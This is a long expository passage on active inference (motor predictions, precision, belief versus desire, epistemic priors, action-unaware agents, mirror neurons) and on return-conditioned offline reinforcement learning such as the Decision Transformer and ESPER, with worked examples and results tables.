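*Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* expresses this as a rule in which an action a changes at the rate −∂F/∂a, so it always moves in the direction that lowers free energy. An action can affect free energy only through the sensations it changes, so the rule reduces to two factors, the action's effect on the body's sensations and the current error in predicting them. As *The Anatomy of Inference* points out, the brain could also remove the error by revising its expectation to match the motionless arm. Perception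 works this way, but Adams and colleagues argue that in movement the reflexes have to fulfil the prediction before the evidence corrects it.

A prediction of this kind specifies the result of a movement, rather than how hard each muscle should pull, as a motor command would. The pull needed to produce that result depends on where the limb already is. Adams and colleagues cite experiments by Michael Graziano in which electrical stimulation of one point in a monkey's motor cortex activated the biceps or the triceps, depending on how far the arm was bent. Half a second of stimulation brought the arm to the same place from different starting positions. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that such long stimulation is unnatural and that other researchers dispute what it shows.

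Adams and colleagues' main evidence is anatomical. In the visual system, connections running down from higher areas spread widely and tend to modulate the cells they reach, while connections running up are more focused and tend to drive them. They take the descending connections to carry predictions and the ascending ones to carry prediction errors. They reason that if the brain moved the body by command, the connections running down from motor cortex should be the driving kind. They reviewed published findings and concluded that these connections are mostly the modulating kind, though the layers of cortex where they begin are an exception.

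This is a stronger argument against simple commands than for predictions. In an older rival, threshold control theory, the brain sets the muscle length at which a reflex starts to act, and the limb settles where the reflex balances the load. Adams and colleagues describe this theory as closely related to theirs. It also leaves the final commands to the reflexes, but the brain sends down a setting rather than a prediction of any sensation.

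The prediction must also persist despite contrary evidence, since at the start of a reach all the signals from the arm indicate that it is still. In active inference, this depends on *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a source of information. In the simplest case, the brain's estimate is a weighted average. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is 10 centimetres forward while the sensory signals indicate 0. If the prediction has nine times as much weight as the signals, the estimate is 9 centimetres, which is badly wrong about where the hand is but gives the reflexes a large error to remove. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 1 centimetre, which is nearly accurate but would produce almost no reach.

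### Belief and desire

*A Duet for one* describes the start of a movement as a belief that we will make it, which the nervous system spells out as detailed predictions of sensation. Some defenders of active inference extend this to motivation in general. On their account a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to stay hungry. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, quote one such group, for whom desired outcomes are simply those "that an agent believes, a priori, it will obtain". The agent acts because it expects to be the kind of agent that reaches its preferred states. (Whether an intention is itself a belief about what one will do is an older dispute among philosophers.)

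"Expects" has two senses here. A shipwrecked sailor expects food in the sense that surviving members of his species are usually fed, but he also has excellent evidence that he will go hungry today. To ration his biscuits, he needs both the prediction of hunger and the motive to avoid it, which comes from the first kind of expectation.

Yon and colleagues object that a single kind of state cannot serve as both belief and desire. A belief should change when it doesn't fit the world, whereas a desire gives the agent a reason to change the world. In active inference, a prediction moves the body only if it has high precision, and giving it more weight means giving less to the evidence that could correct it. So while a prediction works as a desire, it cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. But people perceive their movements as they make them. If something disturbs a reach halfway,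 they correct it, which requires them to represent both where the hand is and where it should be.

Yon and colleagues add two clinical cases. Some people with addictions feel compelled to take a drug they do not expect to enjoy, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. They also report an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein, who argued in 2018 that predictions cannot motivate action unless one assumes that an implausible number of very specific predictions are built into the brain.

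Defenders have answered mainly by giving some predictions a special status. Yon and colleagues describe one reply, that the brain adjusts precision flexibly across the levels of its hierarchy, so a high-level prediction can stay fixed while lower levels track the arm. They accept that some levels may not separate belief from desire, but deny that this could be true of every level. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that certain "first priors" can motivate action because they take priority over other predictions. This may explain why hunger moves the rat to act and a forecast of rain does not. But a prediction that keeps its priority whatever the evidence, and that the agent acts to fulfil, functions as what philosophers call a desire. *Active inference and speech motor control* shows that monitoring a movement also remains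 an open problem for researchers who apply the theory to speech.

The objection is much weaker against the planning formula, which contains two distributions over the same observations. The sailor can give food a probability of 0.01 under every plan in Q(o | u) and 0.95 in P(o | C) without contradicting himself, and the risk term measures the gap between them. The formula can also account for the addict's taking the drug, though not for the craving. If habit favours taking the drug by 20 to 1 but the drug's expected free energy is worse by 2, the odds of taking it are 20 × exp(−2), or 2.7 to 1. The agent then correctly predicts that it will probably take a drug it does not expect to like.

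But the formula gives this answer by representing belief and desire separately. The belief, Q(o | u), changes with the evidence, but the desire, P(o | C), does not change when the sailor goes hungry, and a day without food does not show that it was wrong. P(o | C) is not a forecast by the test used for other distributions over behaviour, and replacing it with a table of rewards equal to its logarithms would not change any choice. The claim that desires are only predictions therefore depends on the motor version, where one estimate serves as both report and target, and the evidence from corrected reaches counts against the claim in that version.

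### Where value enters the model

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) draws the same distinction between active inference and control as inference. In control as inference, the agent keeps an accurate model of what its actions would lead to and brings in goals by conditioning on a separate optimality variable. Active inference instead puts goals into the model's priors, which biases the model to give desired outcomes more probability than the evidence supports.

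In simple cases the two methods give the same result. When the display is broken, the commuter checks it with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 0.43. An agent that conditions on success, with a uniform action prior and rewards of log 0.3 and log 0.4, checks it with the same probability. An observer could not tell from her behaviour alone which method she had used. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) makes a more general case. It starts from inference-based control with hidden states and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference.

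Active inference and control as inference differ when information or luck matters. Active inference rewards a plan for changing the agent's beliefs about hidden states. According to the 2021 comparison, control as inference instead has a complexity term, which measures divergence between distributions over states, and it has no bonus for gaining information.

In the drawbridge example, the river road is an even gamble between rewards of 0 and −10, while the main road gives a certain −1. Conditioning on success gave the river road a probability of 58 per cent. If the preference distribution is proportional to the exponential of the reward, the first part of G is the average negative reward over the outcomes the agent actually expects. The gamble therefore adds 5 to G, less 0.69 for learning the state of the bridge. The agent takes the river road 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with about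 2 per cent under the method that holds the environment fixed, and curiosity accounts for the difference. So if the agent computes G from accurate predictions, the bias in its model does not make it expect the bridge to be down.

### What plain inference leaves out

If perception, learning and action all minimise variational free energy, planning should do so too. Researchers have usually computed G separately, by listing the possible plans or searching through a tree of them. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries show how to get the same scores from variational inference. They multiply the model by the preference distribution and by three further factors, which they call *epistemic priors*. One favours plans that keep many future states open, another favours states that give clear observations, and the third favours observations from which the agent would learn about the fixed features of its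 world. Minimising F on this enlarged model minimises the average of G over plans, plus a penalty for departing from the original model.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries say they chose these factors to produce this sum. Each factor also depends on the distribution that the agent is still computing, so the agent has to solve for both together. The result shows that variational inference can express this kind of planning, but it gives no independent reason to value information.

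They tested it in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm has it. Over 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Neither an agent using plain inference nor one using the planning inference of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues ever visited the cue. They chose the rewarded arm 48 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively.

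In the task with the knob, the move that reaches the goal depends on where the agent is. A harder maze added a cue to this task. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded every time. An agent using the standard method, which scores fixed plans by their expected free energy, visited the cue in 66 per cent of episodes and succeeded in 61 per cent. Like the marginal MAP planner in the original task, it chose as if it could not react later, so it undervalued the cue. An agent using Sophisticated Inference, an older method that predicts how the agent's beliefs will change and what it will then do, succeeded in 94 per cent.

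Epistemic priors did no better than planning inference in a larger task, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. Agents using either method succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for plain inference. The key and door came into view as the agent moved around, so it had little need to go looking for information.

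Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrote the epistemic priors as entropies added to the free energy of the ordinary model with preferences. They argue that full planning by expected free energy also needs the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. At each time step the agent adds the following terms to the quantity it minimises, with θ standing for the unknown fixed features of the world:

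| Added term | Effect |
|---|---|
| + H(action given state) | Penalises undecided actions (the planning correction) |
| − H(next state given state and action) | Favours keeping several next states open |
| + H(observation given state and θ) | Penalises ambiguity |
| + H(observation given state and θ) − H(observation given state) | Rewards novelty |

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues present the planning correction as a penalty on plans that rely on luck, but planning inference still favoured the drawbridge. With preferences proportional to the exponential of the reward, adding the other terms in the table only raises the drawbridge's value from −0.69 to −0.68, still above the main road's −1. The minimisation can still shift the predicted odds of the bridge, although it incurs a penalty for doing so. By contrast, the agent rejected the drawbridge when G was computed from the true odds.

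They compared five methods in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with holes, and one action permanently sharpens its sensors. In RockSample, it can check rocks from a distance before deciding which to collect. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hazards it can detect only by faint signs in neighbouring squares. A scan makes these signs clearer for one step.

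| Method | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and next-state term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, valuing clear observations was enough, because the sharper sensors stay on. A check in RockSample gives one reading and changes nothing else, so it has value only for an agent that counts what it would learn about the rocks. The agent with all the corrections collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks. The others walked straight to the exit for its reward of 1, because collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average. The next-state term made a difference only in Wumpus World, where moves sometimes don't go as intended.

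These comparisons are good evidence that the information terms help, but weak evidence that an agent also needs the planning correction. Every method except plain inference included that correction, so no agent in the experiment had the information terms without it. In the earlier paper by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, agents with the information terms but no planning correction succeeded every time in the maze with the knob, where agents using plain inference always chose the safe option. The two papers used different tasks and algorithms. The newer algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues had to tune it separately for each environment.

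## How an active inference agent tells its own actions from another's

A person who reaches for a cup in the dark knows roughly where her hand is. Her muscles and joints signal its position, and her brain may also keep track of the commands it sent them. Many theories of movement assume that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, called an *efference copy*, and uses it to predict what the movement will feel like. The brain can then discount the sensations it caused itself.

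In active inference there is no obvious motor command to copy, because the brain sends down predictions of sensation that the reflexes fulfil. Active inference researchers have mostly followed threshold control theory, whose supporters hold that the brain neither has nor needs explicit information about its own motor signals. An agent that works this way has to infer what it just did from what it senses.

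*The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) distinguishes the brain's predictions of how a movement will feel, which replace the motor command, from its predictions of what the other senses will register, which serve the same function as the efference copy. Both views therefore hold that the brain anticipates the results of its movements, but they disagree about whether it has a record of which movement it made.

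### Inferring one's own past

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares two kinds of simulated agent. An *action-aware* agent remembers its past actions, as agents in control as inference normally do. An *action-unaware* agent has no memory of them, and its model has a variable for the plan it may be following, which covers the whole episode, but none for the action it performed.

The action-aware agent can discard every plan that begins differently from what it did. The plans that remain share the same past, so it only has to compare their futures, using the expected free energy G. The action-unaware agent has to keep all the plans. For each plan u, it works out which states it would have passed through if it had been following u, and computes the variational free energy F(u) of its observations on that assumption. F is high for a plan that cannot explain what the agent has seen.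 The probability that it is following u is then

Q(u) ∝ exp(−F(u) − G(u)),

where G counts only the steps still to come. If the agent's beliefs about the states are exact, exp(−F(u)) is the probability of its observations under the plan. The formula is then Bayes' rule, with exp(−G(u)) as the prior.

Suppose the commuter is cycling half asleep and can't remember whether she turned left or right at a fork. She prefers the rest of the left-hand route, so exp(−G) favours that plan by three to one. Based on this preference alone, she is 75 per cent sure that she turned left. This is a sensible guess because she chooses her plans by the same score, so she can use it to infer her past actions as well as to predict her future ones. Then she passes a canal, which she would see with probability 0.9 after a right turn and 0.1 after a left turn. The odds that she turned left are now 3 × 0.1/0.9, or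 one to three, so she is 75 per cent sure that she turned right.

For each possible action, either kind of agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that specify that action at the present step. It then takes the action with the highest total.

### Two small mazes

The first test was a T-shaped maze with the goal in the left arm. Each episode allowed three moves in any of four directions, so there were 64 possible plans. The agents could always see where they were, and every move had a fixed effect, but they had to learn what the moves did. Ten agents of each kind had 100 episodes to learn this.

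All ten action-aware agents failed in the first six episodes. From episode 33 onwards, they all reached the goal in all but a handful of episodes. The action-unaware agents performed steadily from episode 36 and made a few more mistakes overall. The two kinds of agent learned almost identical models of the moves.

The second test was a 3-by-3 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Agents had four moves, which gave 256 possible plans, six of them optimal. Over 180 episodes, the agents did less well than in the first test. All ten action-aware agents succeeded in the same episode for the first time in episode 37, and all ten action-unaware agents did so in episode 38. The success rate then fell below 50 per cent in some episodes, with the deepest drops among the action-unaware agents. From about episode 60, it mostly stayed above 60 per cent for both kinds.

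In both groups, some poor plans came to have higher probabilities than the optimal ones. Their misleadingly low expected free energy outweighed F, which counted against them. The paper leaves the cause to future work, but the lack of a record of past actions cannot be the main cause, because the agents that had a record also relapsed. In these agents, F also depended on more than the past. It differed between plans at the first step, before the agent had moved, because the agents' approximate method of inference gives a lower F to plans whose results they can predict confidently.

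Planning without a record of past actions takes much more computation. At each step, an action-aware agent updates one set of beliefs about its past, while an action-unaware agent updates one set for every plan. With four possible moves at each step, a ten-move episode has more than a million plans. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* acknowledges that this rules out larger tasks for now, and suggests that such agents suit fixed-length episodes, because each plan has to run from the first step to the last.

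With ten agents in each group, a lead of one or three episodes is weak evidence of which kind learns faster. The mazes also make it unusually easy for an agent to infer its own actions, because nothing else ever moves it. Once it knows what the moves do, it can usually work out which one it made by comparing its position before and after.

Suppose instead that an agent is equally likely to stay still or step right, and that when it stays, the wind blows it one square to the right with probability 0.2. If it finds itself one square to the right, an action-unaware agent assigns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, to having stepped there. If it had stayed still, it could have used a record of its action to work out that the wind had moved it. The experiments show that an agent can manage without such a record when it is the only cause of change in its world. They do not test whether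 it could separate its own effects from those of the wind or another agent.

### One model for writing and for watching

Someone watching another person write also has to infer a plan of action from its visible results. Friston, Mattout and Kilner (2011) argue in *Action understanding and active inference* that the brain can do this with the same model it uses to produce its own movements, and they simulate handwriting to show how.

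The simulated agent has an arm with two joints. Its model contains six hidden states that become active one after another in a cycle, each paired with a location in front of the agent. While a state is active, the agent expects its finger to move towards that location. Adams and colleagues describe this as a prior belief that an invisible moving target will attract the finger. The model uses the active state to predict what the agent will see and what it will feel in its joints.

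When the agent acts, prediction errors in its joints move the arm until the prediction comes true. The finger passes through the six locations in turn, and its path looks like a row of joined letters when drawn out sideways, as if on moving paper. The letters come entirely from what the agent expects, since the simulated physics of the arm contains nothing about writing.

For the watching condition, Friston and colleagues recorded this movement and played it back, so the agent saw the same strokes without making them. The agent inferred from vision alone which of the six states was active, with a slight delay. One of the states responded during the finger's downstrokes but not its upstrokes, both when the agent wrote and when it watched.

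The simulation shows that one model can do both jobs, but under very favourable conditions, because the agent watched a replay of its own movement, made by an arm exactly like its own. It does not show how well a model of one's own movements would work for a real observer, who has to interpret the movements of people with longer arms or messier handwriting.

### What the agent switches off

A watcher's model also predicts how the movement would feel. If the commuter uses her own arm-raising model to understand a friend raising an arm, the model predicts that she will feel her own arm rising. Her arm is resting on a table, so this prediction is in error. Her reflexes could remove the error by raising her arm, in which case she would copy every movement she saw. Or she could wrongly conclude from her motionless arm that nobody was raising an arm.

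Friston and colleagues avoid both problems by greatly reducing the precision, or weight, of the signals from the joints while the agent watches. The reflexes respond to the error multiplied by this weight, so when the weight is near zero, even a large error produces no movement. Visual signals keep their full weight. *Reflections on agranular architecture* (2013) gives the same explanation for why people do not automatically mimic what they see, and notes that young infants sometimes do.

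Psychologists had already proposed ideomotor theories, in which acting and perceiving share representations in the brain. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, points out that these theories don't specify how a shared representation causes movement. Active inference explains this by changes in the weight given to sensory signals.

The weights also have to change during the agent's own movements. Otherwise, evidence that the arm is still would override the prediction that it is reaching. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* proposes that the brain lowers the weight of sensory evidence during movement, which is known as *sensory attenuation*. The brain must control the weight of the muscles' error signal separately in two places. The signal needs a high weight in the spinal cord, where it drives the reflexes, and a low weight in the brain, where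 it would correct the prediction.

Sensory attenuation would explain why a person's own touch feels weaker than someone else's. In the force-matching experiment, a machine presses on a participant's finger, and the participant then presses on the same finger with the other hand until the force feels equal. People consistently press too hard. A simulated agent with sensory attenuation reproduced the human results almost exactly. Without attenuation, the illusion disappeared and the agent drew false conclusions that resemble delusions.

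An efference copy can also explain why the touch feels weak, so the simulation's fit to the force-matching results doesn't show that the brain lacks one. In this explanation, the brain uses the copy to predict the pressure on the finger and subtracts that prediction from what it feels. An unexpected tap from someone else during the movement could distinguish the two explanations. Subtraction removes only the predicted sensation, so the tap should feel as strong as usual. If the brain instead gives sensation less weight during movement, the tap should feel weaker too.

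This mechanism assumes that prediction errors cause movements, which Vance (2017) rejects in *Action Prevents Error*. He agrees that minds try to minimise prediction error, but argues that actions prevent errors from arising instead of removing them afterwards. If he is right, reducing the weight of prediction errors cannot explain why an observer stays still, because those errors don't cause movement.

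### The evidence from mirror neurons

Friston and colleagues compare the state that responded to downstrokes with *mirror neurons*, cells that change their activity both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another do so. Researchers first found them in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys, and later in several other areas, including the primary motor cortex. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (Steinhorst and Funke, 2014) explains that the evidence for a similar system in humans is mostly indirect, because finding mirror neurons requires recording from single cells inside the skull, which researchers cannot ethically do in healthy people.

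If the brain used one model for both acting and watching, we would expect to find mirror neurons. But they could also be a by-product of learning. Whenever a monkey grasps a nut, it sees its own hand close while its grasping cells are active. After enough repetitions, the sight of a closing hand alone will activate those cells, even if the hand is someone else's. Critics conclude that mirror neurons result from association and so cannot contribute to understanding what others do.

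Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, reply that mirror neurons may develop through association and still help the brain infer what others are doing. (Kilner also worked on the handwriting simulation.) The reply is sound as far as it goes, since how a connection formed does not determine what it does. Active inference needs something like this learning, because the model has to connect how a movement looks with how it feels, and an agent can learn that connection by watching its own hand.

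The reply shows only that mirror neurons could help with understanding. *Bayesian Action–Perception Computational Model* (2011), a separate attempt to model writing and reading together, describes an experiment in which part of the motor cortex was active both when people wrote letters and when they read them without moving. It was not active when they looked at equally complex invented letters that they had never written. This is good evidence that practice links the sight of a letter to the movement that produces it, but the readers might have recognised the letters equally well without the motor activity. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* (2015) reports that the role of the motor system in perceiving actions was still in dispute after decades of research. If disrupting the motor areas made people worse at recognising actions, that would be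 stronger evidence that these areas help with recognition than further recordings of their activity.

### "I will do this" and "she will do this"

On this account, "I will write an *a*" and "she will write an *a*" can be the same expectation, carried by the same states of the same model. They differ in whether the body or the expectation changes when the expectation and the senses disagree. If the commuter is about to write, the error in her joints has a high weight in her reflexes and her arm moves to fit the expectation, so her prediction tends to make itself true. If she is watching a friend, the error has too little weight to move her arm, and what she sees changes the expectation, so her prediction can turn out to be wrong.

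This explains how one model can serve two purposes, but the handwriting simulation does not show how an agent finds out which purpose applies. Friston and colleagues set the weights themselves for each condition, so the agent never had to work out whose hand was moving. If an agent sees a hand writing while its own arm feels still, the hand must be somebody else's, but the simulated agent ignores the feeling of its arm when it watches. A complete account would need another part of the model to infer who is acting and set the weights accordingly.

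The setting also has to be more flexible than a single switch, because people can drink coffee while watching a friend write, and can notice a nudge at the elbow. They could do neither if watching turned down all the signals from their joints. More plausibly, watching one action makes it somewhat harder to perform a different one. The model in *An active inference model of hierarchical action understanding, learning and imitation* (Proietti, Pezzulo and Tessari, 2023) behaves this way. The actions it infers by watching guide its imitation, and interfere when it has to perform a different action.

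The model in the handwriting simulation has only one set of states for the movement, so it can represent only one writer at a time. This may be enough when two people share a script. *A Duet for one* considers two agents that try to predict each other, and concludes that each really predicts itself, provided that they carry out the predictions. When two singers know the same song, neither needs a separate forecast of the other, because the same expectation of the next note fits whoever is singing. But when the commuter meets a man in a narrow corridor, she has to expect at the same moment that she will step left and that he will keep straight on. Her model needs two predictions, each labelled with the person it is about, and the weight of the signals from her joints cannot supply those labels.

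## Return-conditioned models and whose actions they predict

The handwriting agent used a model of its own movements to interpret someone else's. Return-conditioned models instead learn from records of other agents' actions and use what they learn to choose their own. Each record includes the total reward that followed, so a user can specify a high total and get the actions that usually went with it.

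### From recorded episodes to actions

These models belong to *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without trying actions itself. Most offline methods learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow a state or an action. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) instead trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next action in a recorded episode.

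The *return-to-go* at a given step is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 3 and 2. Chen and colleagues compute these totals after the episode has ended and write the episode as the sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

where R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. The network reads the last K steps, or 3K items, and each prediction can draw only on items that have already appeared. When it reaches the state sₜ, it predicts the action aₜ. If the actions are discrete, such as the buttons of a video game, training minimises

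L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | Rₜ, sₜ, earlier items).

This is the logarithmic penalty applied to forecasts of what the demonstrators did. If the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the network outputs a single action, and the penalty is the squared distance between that action and the recorded one.

To use the trained network for control, the user chooses a target return, such as an expert's score, and enters it with the starting state. The network outputs an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new target and state to the sequence, and runs the network again to get the next action. If the target is 10 and the first reward is 4, the target for the second action is 6.

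Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a search for the shortest path through a graph, where every step earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal. They trained the network only on random walks, but it produced shortest paths when they asked for the highest possible return at each point.

On a set of simulated walking and running tasks, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong value-based method, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the data averaged 46.4. The results on four Atari games were more mixed. The Decision Transformer beat CQL at Breakout but scored 15 to CQL's 104 at Qbert. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data. In most environments the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these versions, which suggests that asking for a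 high return works much like imitating only the best episodes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already proposed conditioning on a return in 2019, under the name *upside-down reinforcement learning*, for agents that are still collecting their own experience. The Trajectory Transformer, which appeared in the same year as the Decision Transformer, also models episodes as sequences, but it chooses actions by searching through possible continuations for ones with high reward.

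### What the model learns

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training produces the demonstrators' own action probabilities, given the state and the return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to break these into parts. If μ is the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and g is the requested return, then

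p(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s).

The first factor is how often the demonstrators took the action in that state. The second is how often they got the return g after taking it, and the denominator is how often they got g from that state overall. The model therefore copies the behaviour policy but gives more weight to actions that more often preceded the requested return.

The commuter's colleague made the same calculation when he saw her at her desk on time. A Decision Transformer trained on her mornings and conditioned on a return of 1 would cycle with the same probability, 0.25 × 0.80 / 0.65, or 0.31. More data would only bring the model's probability closer to this figure.

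All three factors describe the demonstrators. Even p(g | s, a), which looks like a fact about the action, depends on what the demonstrators did afterwards. Nothing in the formula refers to the policy that the model itself will follow. In control as inference, by contrast, the action prior can be uniform and describe nobody. (If the demonstrators could see something that the model cannot, their actions carry hidden information, which causes further errors.)

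A return-conditioned model's action probabilities are accurate if they match what the demonstrators did in the episodes that ended with the requested return. We can test them on recorded episodes that the model has not seen. Once the model samples its actions from these probabilities, they also describe its own behaviour, by construction. But nothing in the training ensures that the model's own episodes will end with the requested return.

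The model's choice depends entirely on the probabilities it learned, because it does not compare options. If the commuter had taken the bus nine mornings in ten, a model conditioned on arriving on time would choose the bicycle only 13 per cent of the time, even though cycling would be just as likely to get the commuter there on time as before.

### Copying a lucky gamble

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how much the result can differ from the target. In their example, the demonstrators choose each of three actions equally often. The safe action always gives a return of 1. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The other gamble also loses on average and never returns exactly 1.

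Suppose the data contain 300 episodes, 100 for each action. The reward is 1 in all 100 safe episodes and in 50 of the episodes with the first gamble. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 learns from these 150 episodes, a third of which are gambles, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1, or about −0.17, whereas the safe action always gives 1.

More data would not help, because the model would still learn about the gamble only from episodes where it paid off. Exact inference led to the same mistake in the commuter's drawbridge example, but the error there came from assuming success at every step, not from asking for a return that some demonstrators reached by luck.

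Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which goals a model of this kind can reach reliably. It assumes that the model has learned the demonstrators' conditional probabilities perfectly, that it remembers the whole episode so far, and that the goal sometimes occurs in the data. The model then reaches the goal every time if and only if

p(next state | history) = p(next state | history, goal reached),

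where the history includes the latest action. In other words, learning that an episode reached the goal must not change the odds of anything the environment does.

This is because the probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The model copies the choices from the episodes that reached the goal. If the environment also responds as it did in those episodes, the model reproduces them in full and so reaches the goal. The gamble doesn't meet this condition, because it has a 50 per cent chance of paying 1 but always paid 1 in the episodes that the model imitates.

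The condition holds at the commuter's fork, where one turning leads to work and the other to a building site. Riders who arrived on time by the river road took the turning to work more often than riders overall, but the model can copy them because the turning is a choice. At the drawbridge, the punctual riders differ from the rest in the state of the bridge, which the model does not control.

In an earlier draft of the theorem, the condition covered only the latest state and action. Another group found a counterexample, and Paster and colleagues corrected the condition to cover the whole history.

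Their remedy, called ESPER, trains a Decision Transformer on average returns instead of actual returns. A network first sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help to predict the environment's responses. ESPER then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster. In the gambling example, a cluster might contain all the episodes with one action. The winning and losing gambles would then both have the label −2.5, and a request for a return of 1 would produce the safe action.

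Paster and colleagues compare a cluster to the data from a single policy. Setting a target return then amounts to selecting demonstrators of a certain average ability, rather than episodes in which someone did well.

They tested ESPER on the gambling example and two games. In Connect Four, the agent moves first, so it can always win by playing perfectly. It can also stack pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if its opponent fails to block there. The opponent fails to do so 20 per cent of the time but otherwise plays perfectly. Half of the data came from a near-perfect player and half from one that always stacked on the right. The other game was a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent gets a reward of 1 for building a tile worth 128. The best possible average is 1 in every task.

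| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues write that return conditioning could not exceed 0.2 (a 60 per cent win rate), and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. The other two rows show the failure clearly. In 2048, return conditioning did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5 per cent of them, whereas ESPER improved.

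Paster and colleagues chose these tasks to expose the problem, so the results do not show how often it arises in practice. On the walking and running tasks, which involve almost no randomness, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well overall. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to the settings used.

### When return conditioning finds the best policy

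Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which a return-conditioned model comes close to its target. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from a fixed rule. Let α be the probability that a recorded episode from the same starting state has the target return, and let H be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the program lowers the target by each reward received, as the Decision Transformer's does, then with unlimited data

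target − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If the environment is fully deterministic, ε is zero and the model achieves its target. It is then optimal if the user asks for the best return possible from the starting state and this return sometimes occurs in the data.

The guarantee weakens quickly when outcomes are partly random. In a ten-step episode where something unexpected happens once in a thousand steps, the model falls short by at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if one recorded episode in ten reached the target. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible 10.

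Two small examples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that these losses can occur. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives 1 with a probability of 0.01. A model conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, because the first never gives exactly 1. Conditioning on 0.99 would solve this, but the user has to know to choose that value.

In the other example, no requested reward makes the model choose the good action reliably. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.01, and both otherwise give 0. The demonstrators took the good action only 1 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 is 99 times as likely after the good action, but the demonstrators took the bad action 99 times as often, so the two actions are equally likely given a reward of 1. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore averages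 0.5, whereas always taking the good action would average 0.99.

With limited data, the method can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a problem with two equally common first actions, one good and one bad. After the good action, a rewarding step earns 1, but the demonstrators take such a step only one time in ten. After the bad action, a rewarding step earns 0.5, and they take it half the time. A total of 3 is about 16 times as likely to have followed the bad first action, so a model conditioned on a total of 3 will usually choose the bad one. Only a total above half the number of steps rules out the bad first action, and with 20 steps, fewer than one episode in ten billion has such a total.

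A related weakness is that the model generally cannot join parts of different episodes, an ability researchers call *stitching*. Suppose some recorded commuters cycle from a suburb to the station and then walk to work, while others start at the station and take a fast tram. Nobody cycles to the station and then takes the tram. A value-based method can learn from the tram riders that the station is a good place to be, and work out the combined route. A return-conditioned model has no such route to imitate, because no recorded episode from the suburb achieves the combined route's return.

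Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. In one task, a penalty zone surrounded the goal, so random walks that reached the goal usually lost more than they gained. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though a value-based method outperformed them. Value-based methods also did better on most of the standard datasets, but the Decision Transformer beat them on a dataset of 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen. The demonstrations were good but covered few situations, which made values hard to learn.

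Conditioning on a higher return than the demonstrators achieved does not solve these problems. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target return up to about the highest return in the data and falls sharply for targets above that.

### How much conditioning can improve on the demonstrators

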